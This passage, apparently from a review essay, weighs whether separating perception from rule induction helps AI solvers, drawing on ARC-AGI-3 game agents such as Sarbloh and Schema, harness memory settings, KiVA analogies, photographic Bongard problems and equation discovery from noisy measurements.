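ARC grids suit separation unusually well. Every cell has one exact colour, there is no noise, and a few lines of code can find most of the objects. The solver also gets all its demonstrations at the start. A method that works under these conditions may fail when the solver has to choose its own observations, when objects have no clear edges, or when the data aren't images.

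### What changes when the puzzle is a game?

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, keeps the exact grids but replaces the demonstrations with games. An agent receives a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, chooses one of up to seven actions, and receives the next grid. Nobody tells it which object it controls, what the actions do or how to win. Each move produces something like a demonstration, with a grid and an action as the input and the next grid as the output. The agent has to find rules that explain these moves and decide which moves are worth trying.

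The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), penalises wasted moves. If people need *h* actions for a level and the agent takes *a*, the level earns

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

so an agent that takes twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the third, and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/21, or about 18%. Computation between moves costs nothing, so a solver can analyse each grid as thoroughly as it likes.

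The language model in such an agent works inside a harness, a program that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that the designer of the harness decides whether the model receives pictures, digits, summaries of objects or some mixture. Separate perception is one of these options.

### A perception engine for games

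Banwait (2026) makes the most explicit case for separate perception on ARC-AGI-3, arguing in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception rather than planning limits current agents. Banwait's system, Sarbloh, treats each connected region of a single colour as an object and tracks the objects from one grid to the next. Ordinary code then computes relations, such as how many steps it takes to reach an object or whether two shapes match after rotation and resizing. In one game, this reveals that an icon at the edge of the screen has the same shape as the goal, but rotated and twice as large.

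The engine also guesses each object's role from a list of eight, including the player, the goal and the bar that shows how many moves remain. Each guess comes with a confidence level and a test that takes one action. For example, if the orange and blue square is the player, pressing an arrow key should move it one tile. In a recorded game, a single key press confirmed two guesses, because the square moved and the bar got shorter.

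Banwait compared nine ways of presenting a game's opening grid. An answer key written in advance listed seven things to convey for each of two games, including the object the player controls, the goal and a winning plan. Each item was worth two points, for a maximum of 28.

| Presentation | What it contains | Score | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat listing | Every cell and object, as text | 3 | 3,500 |
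| Exploded inventory | An enlarged copy of each distinct object | 3 | 180 |
| Surprise map | Unusual patterns highlighted | 4 | 270 |
| Look-alike threads | Links between matching shapes | 6 | 140 |
| Blueprint | A redrawn map of floor, walls and objects | 8 | 100 |
| Foresight strip | The predicted result of each action | 12 | 140 |
| Visual routines | Computed relations, such as distances | 15 | 240 |
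| Role ledger | Guessed roles, with tests | 20 | 380 |
| Fused briefing | Map, computed relations and guessed roles | 25 | 370 |

A correct list of objects was nearly useless by itself, and the improvement came from adding relations and roles. But most of the answer key concerns what objects are for, so a presentation that names roles has a large advantage. Banwait also knew which presentation was which while grading. The two games had served as development examples, and the list of roles fits them closely.

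The other 23 public games gave a better test.

| Check on the 23 other games | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recover every cell from a screenshot | 23 of 23 games |
| Identify the object the player controls | 6 of 14 games |
| Find the bar that shows the moves left | 10 of 20 games |
| Identify objects that respond to a click | 7 of 29 objects |
| Predict the effects of the arrow keys | 1 of 16 games |

The first row shows only that the code can read colours from a screenshot, though Banwait describes it as perfect spatial accuracy. Sarbloh gets the grid directly when it plays, so it doesn't need this step. The relations are correct by construction if the objects are, but they may not be useful in a new game. The role guesses, which had contributed most to the score on the two development games, were right half the time or less.

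Sarbloh therefore labels the relations as certain and the roles as guesses. The distinction is sensible, but some of the "certain" facts also depend on guesses. The engine counts steps from the object the player controls, but it has to infer both which object that is and the size of the tile grid. In an early version, a gauge at the edge of the screen disrupted the grid-size inference whenever the player moved, and all the distance facts disappeared.

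The engine also has to select which facts to include in a briefing, which has room for only 20 lines. One game's opening grid contains 792 pairs of aligned objects, and in early versions, alignments crowded out the matching shapes and the role guesses. Banwait gives each kind of fact a share of the lines and lets the model look up the rest with code. This is a practical way to compute properties on demand, and it addresses the critics' point that nobody can tell which facts matter before knowing the rule.

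### Did the perception engine improve Sarbloh's play?

In the first experiment, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in four forms. Given the grid as digits, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. It solved the level in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a breakdown of the scene, and 6 when it could also write Python. People take about 10. Almost all the improvement came from replacing the digits with a picture, without a separate scene description. Banwait ran only one trial of each form and describes the experiment as exploratory.

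In another test, on a harder level, the model ran out of actions with only screenshots but won in six with a briefing. Banwait concludes that the model could plan well once it perceived the scene correctly. But a person wrote this briefing, and it explained the game's mechanics as well as the objects. The model no longer had to find the rules, so we can't tell from this test whether perception or rule induction was the obstacle.

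The same problem affects Banwait's analysis of where Sarbloh lost points. In one run on the public games, 72% of the lost points came from levels it never cleared. Banwait attributes these failures to "perceptual misinduction", which covers any wrong belief about what an object is or does. A wrong belief about what an object does is a wrong rule, so the 72% includes an unknown share of failures in rule induction.

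Two full runs on the public games come closest to a direct comparison.

| | Briefing off | Briefing on |
|---|---|---|
| Levels cleared, of 183 | 143 | 138 |
| Score (%) | 59.4 | 63.5 |
| Agent's actions relative to people's (median, cleared levels) | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Hours | 8.2 | 5.4 |

The run with the briefing was more efficient but cleared slightly fewer levels. It had other new features, including a review step for levels where the agent got stuck, and Banwait doesn't present the difference as a measured effect of perception. A gap of four points could easily be chance. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on 20 of the games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If Sarbloh's scores vary as much, two runs of the same version would differ by more than four points almost half the time.

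Sarbloh scored 16.53 on the hidden games of the Kaggle competition. The Duck, the harness that won the competition's first milestone prize, scored 1.21 with a smaller language model. Sarbloh's score rose from 10.98 to 16.53 with the submission that added the perception engine, but that submission also changed the system's memory. When Banwait ran both harnesses on the public games with the same model and hardware, the Duck cleared 129 different levels over four attempts, and Sarbloh cleared 143 in one attempt with the briefing off.

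The Duck's makers, Tufa Labs, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, they found that hand-crafted tools hurt their model and that the model did better when it improvised in code. The runner-up's model worked from pictures of the board and chose one action at a time. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the competition in December with 72.56%, though their final entry may have differed substantially from the Duck.

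### How does Schema revise objects and rules together?

Sarbloh's engine uses the same rules for finding objects in every game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a system that writes these rules while it plays. A language model writes a program *P* that predicts what each action will do:

(predicted next grid, new state) = P(state, current grid, action).

One part of the program turns the grid into objects with properties and relations, and stores anything it needs to remember. The other part predicts how actions change them. In the earlier notation, *P* contains both the perception function *p* and the rule *r*, and the model can edit either.

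Schema then works in a loop. It runs the program on every recorded move and lists the wrong predictions. When the program fits the history, the model can use it to search for a good sequence of actions without taking any real ones. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Suppose the program predicts that an orange key will stay orange when the player moves, but the key turns blue. The model might need a new rule, such as "touching this marker changes the key's colour". Or it might have treated the marker as part of the floor, in which case the list of objects has to change before the rule can be stated, and strict separation would make that change impossible.

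Changing the description can also spoil rules that already worked. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the check against past moves in a game about mirrors, the model changed how it identified the active piece. This improved its predictions on the current level, but the share of the whole history that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check on, the final program explained 99.6%. A solver that revises its perception therefore needs to test each revision on old cases as well as new ones.

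These are the percentage scores on the 25 public games. In the middle column, the same models use Claude Code or Codex, general coding tools that let them keep notes and run programs.

| Model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 |

The improvement is large for every model, but being able to write an object finder can't explain it, since a model could also do that with the coding tools. Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of Schema mattered by removing them and running Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

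| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9 |
| Without the check against past moves | 62.3 |
| Without search inside the program | 59.2 |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4 |

Every part helped, and the largest loss came from continuing with a plan after a prediction had failed. But none of these versions fixes the list of objects and lets only the rules change, which would show how much Schema gains from revising its perception.

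Schema also helps on DiG-bench, where there is little to perceive because the game states are short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. In one game, the agent tests strings of its choice against a hidden rule and then classifies new ones, much like a Bongard problem in text. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games, compared with 11 for a basic harness. At maximum effort, Schema won all 21 and the basic harness won 19. So part of Schema's advantage comes from how it tests and uses rules, rather than from how well it perceives.

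A third benchmark, MazeBench, shows an advantage of keeping the description and the rules separate inside the program. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms. After about 2,600 actions, Schema learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a new ice maze, added the room's layout to the program and used the old rule to find a 38-action route. Every prediction along the way was correct. This is a single example, but it is the kind of reuse that supporters of separation expect.

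### How much depends on memory and other settings?

Large score differences between harnesses can have nothing to do with perception. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the model produced to about a sixth. The model received the same text grids in both cases.

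The effect was even larger in percentage points for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With OpenAI's adapter, which preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter.

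These results weaken the claim that perception governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. If a model goes from 63% to nearly 100% when it can remember its own reasoning, it must already have perceived the games well enough to win them. Separating perception from rule induction could still help weaker models, since a small model may need support that a large one doesn't. Sarbloh runs offline on one graphics card, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

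Astra does write something like a scene description. ARC Prize found that the model invented its own shorthand for a game's objects and mechanics, and used it to plan and to keep track of the game's state. In one game, its notes recorded the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this vindication for those who have long argued for symbolic models of the world, though he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The notes support the view that symbols are useful for reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence for separating perception from rule induction, because one network reads the grid, writes the notes and finds the rules. Astra also seems to choose which facts to record based on its current understanding of the game.

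Other harnesses have also reached the maximum score on public games. NVIDIA reports that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. But these systems differ in many ways, including their models, prompts, memory and planning. As *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) argues, their overall scores can't show which component was responsible.

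Scores on public games can also overstate how well a harness works if someone has tuned it on those games. Lehmann and Vahdati measured this by having language models write their own harnesses and revise them twice, using feedback from five games. Across 27 attempts, the average score rose by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 points on 20 others, and 12 of the harnesses got worse on the others. Sarbloh's role guesses similarly worked well on the two games Banwait had studied and poorly on the rest.

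### Does CoreThink's method transfer to other visual analogies?

KiVA is a set of visual analogies inspired by tasks for children, and it doesn't use ARC's grids. Das and colleagues tested a version of the CoreThink method on 700 KiVA tasks. As on ARC, a language model received the detected patterns as a hint. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model got entirely right.

| Model | Images only | With hints | Extra tasks solved |
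|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 | 79.0 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 42.0 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.7 | 51.0 | 142 |

Claude's improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but Gemini's could be. GPT-4o started only slightly above Claude and gained a third as much, so a model's starting score is a poor guide to how much hints will help it.

The hints used roughly 2,400 to 3,100 extra tokens per task. In their main comparison, Das and colleagues didn't give the models the same number of tokens for free-form reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The hints also include the kind of change that occurs, which is part of the rule.

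The need for new patterns is a more serious limitation. Das and colleagues designed their 22 ARC operations by hand from 100 training tasks, and they had to write a different set for KiVA. The procedure of detecting patterns and passing them on transferred, but people again had to decide which patterns to look for. Das and colleagues suggest that a future system could learn its patterns from data, or have a language model propose new ones and keep those that explain unseen tasks.

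### What happens with photographs?

Photographs are hard to divide into objects, as the slot models showed. To solve Bongard-HOI problems, a system also has to recognize what the people in the photographs are doing. Suppose the positive images show people riding bicycles, and the negative ones show people pushing or repairing them. A list containing "person" and "bicycle", or a caption such as "a man with a bicycle in the street", could be correct for images in both sets and would therefore be useless for finding the concept.

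This makes it surprising that in Vaishnav and Tammet's test on photographic Bongard problems, GPT-4o did best when it reasoned only from its own separate descriptions of the images. This setup strictly separates perception from rule induction, and the photographs are much messier than grids.

The choice of concepts may help explain this. People usually mention riding when they describe a photograph of someone on a bicycle, so a model trained on human captions will often mention it too. Separation works here because everyday descriptions already include many of the distinctions that matter. It would probably work less well for concepts people rarely mention, such as whether the rider's shadow falls to the left.

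The poor results for slots on photographs are consistent with this. A set of slots has a fixed size, whereas a caption can be as long as the image requires and can describe a relation between two objects or add a detail about one of them. So the failure of slots on some photographic benchmarks is evidence against slots as a form of description, not against every separate perception stage.

Comparisons with end-to-end training are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' image networks, trained on Bongard-HOI problems, scored far below GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is much larger, learned from vast numbers of images and texts, and solved a different set of problems. A useful experiment would train two copies of the same VLM, one to answer directly from photographs and the other to answer from captions of those photographs. It would also include concepts that captions usually leave out.

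### What does perception mean for a series of measurements?

Rules can also describe how a quantity changes over time. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot, their symbolic ARC solver, to look for differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change. They report that this version, AlexNot-ODE, rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

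An ARC program has to reproduce every cell, but a sensible equation won't pass exactly through 20 noisy measurements. A polynomial with 20 coefficients could, but it would mostly describe the noise. AlexNot favors programs that compress the data, which suits this problem because an equation with two coefficients and some small errors can be shorter to describe than one with 20 coefficients and no errors.

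There are no objects to find in such data, but a solver may still need to turn the measurements into something else before it looks for a rule. Suppose a cup of coffee starts 60 degrees above room temperature and cools according to

dy/dt = −0.02y,

where *y* is the temperature above that of the room and *t* is the time in minutes. The thermometer gives only *y*. To search for the equation in the most direct way, the solver first has to estimate the rate of change, dy/dt, from neighbouring readings. This step is a kind of perception, and it can go wrong.

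In the first minute, the coffee cools by 1.19 degrees. If each reading can be off by half a degree, the estimated drop could be anything from 0.19 to 2.19 degrees. Readings ten minutes apart narrow the estimate to between 0.99 and 1.19 degrees per minute. But the true rate falls from 1.20 to 0.98 over those ten minutes, so a solver that treats the estimate as the starting rate will usually underestimate it.

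The best spacing between readings depends on the rule. Widely spaced readings or heavy smoothing are fine for coffee that cools gradually, but they would hide the sudden changes in a room where a thermostat switches the heating on and off. A solver that smooths the data before it considers any equations has to guess which kind of process it has. The critics' argument about grouping cells therefore applies here too.

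Some methods avoid the problem by testing equations without estimating rates at all. *Symmetry-Informed Governing Equation Discovery* describes several approaches to finding equations. One of them, SINDy, assumes that the rate of change is a weighted sum of functions from a prepared list, such as *y*, *y*² and sin *y*, and looks for a sum with few terms. The list plays much the same part as a DSL. A later version, Weak SINDy, multiplies both sides of the equation dy/dt = f(y) by a smooth function φ that is zero at the beginning and end of a time interval. Integrating by parts then gives

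−∫ φ′(t) y(t) dt = ∫ φ(t) f(y(t)) dt.

The derivative now applies to φ, which the researchers chose and know exactly, rather than to the noisy measurements. The solver can check a candidate *f* directly against the raw readings, and the integrals average out much of the noise. In effect, the rule search no longer depends on an error-prone perception step.

Another approach learns what to measure and which equation to use at the same time. In a film of a swinging pendulum, for example, the pixels follow no simple equation, but the pendulum's angle does. A system that knows nothing about pendulums has to discover that the angle is the useful quantity. *Symmetry-Informed Governing Equation Discovery* credits Champion and colleagues (2019) with a method that trains a network to compress the data into a few numbers while searching for a short equation that those numbers obey. Because the two are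 trained jointly, the search for a simple equation helps determine how the network describes the data.

AlexNot-ODE's task leaves out most of this difficulty because its data are already series of measurements. The system still has to find the equation, which is real rule induction. But someone had already done the harder part of perception, choosing the quantities that a simple law might relate, just as BACON's creators gave that program the quantities in Kepler's law.
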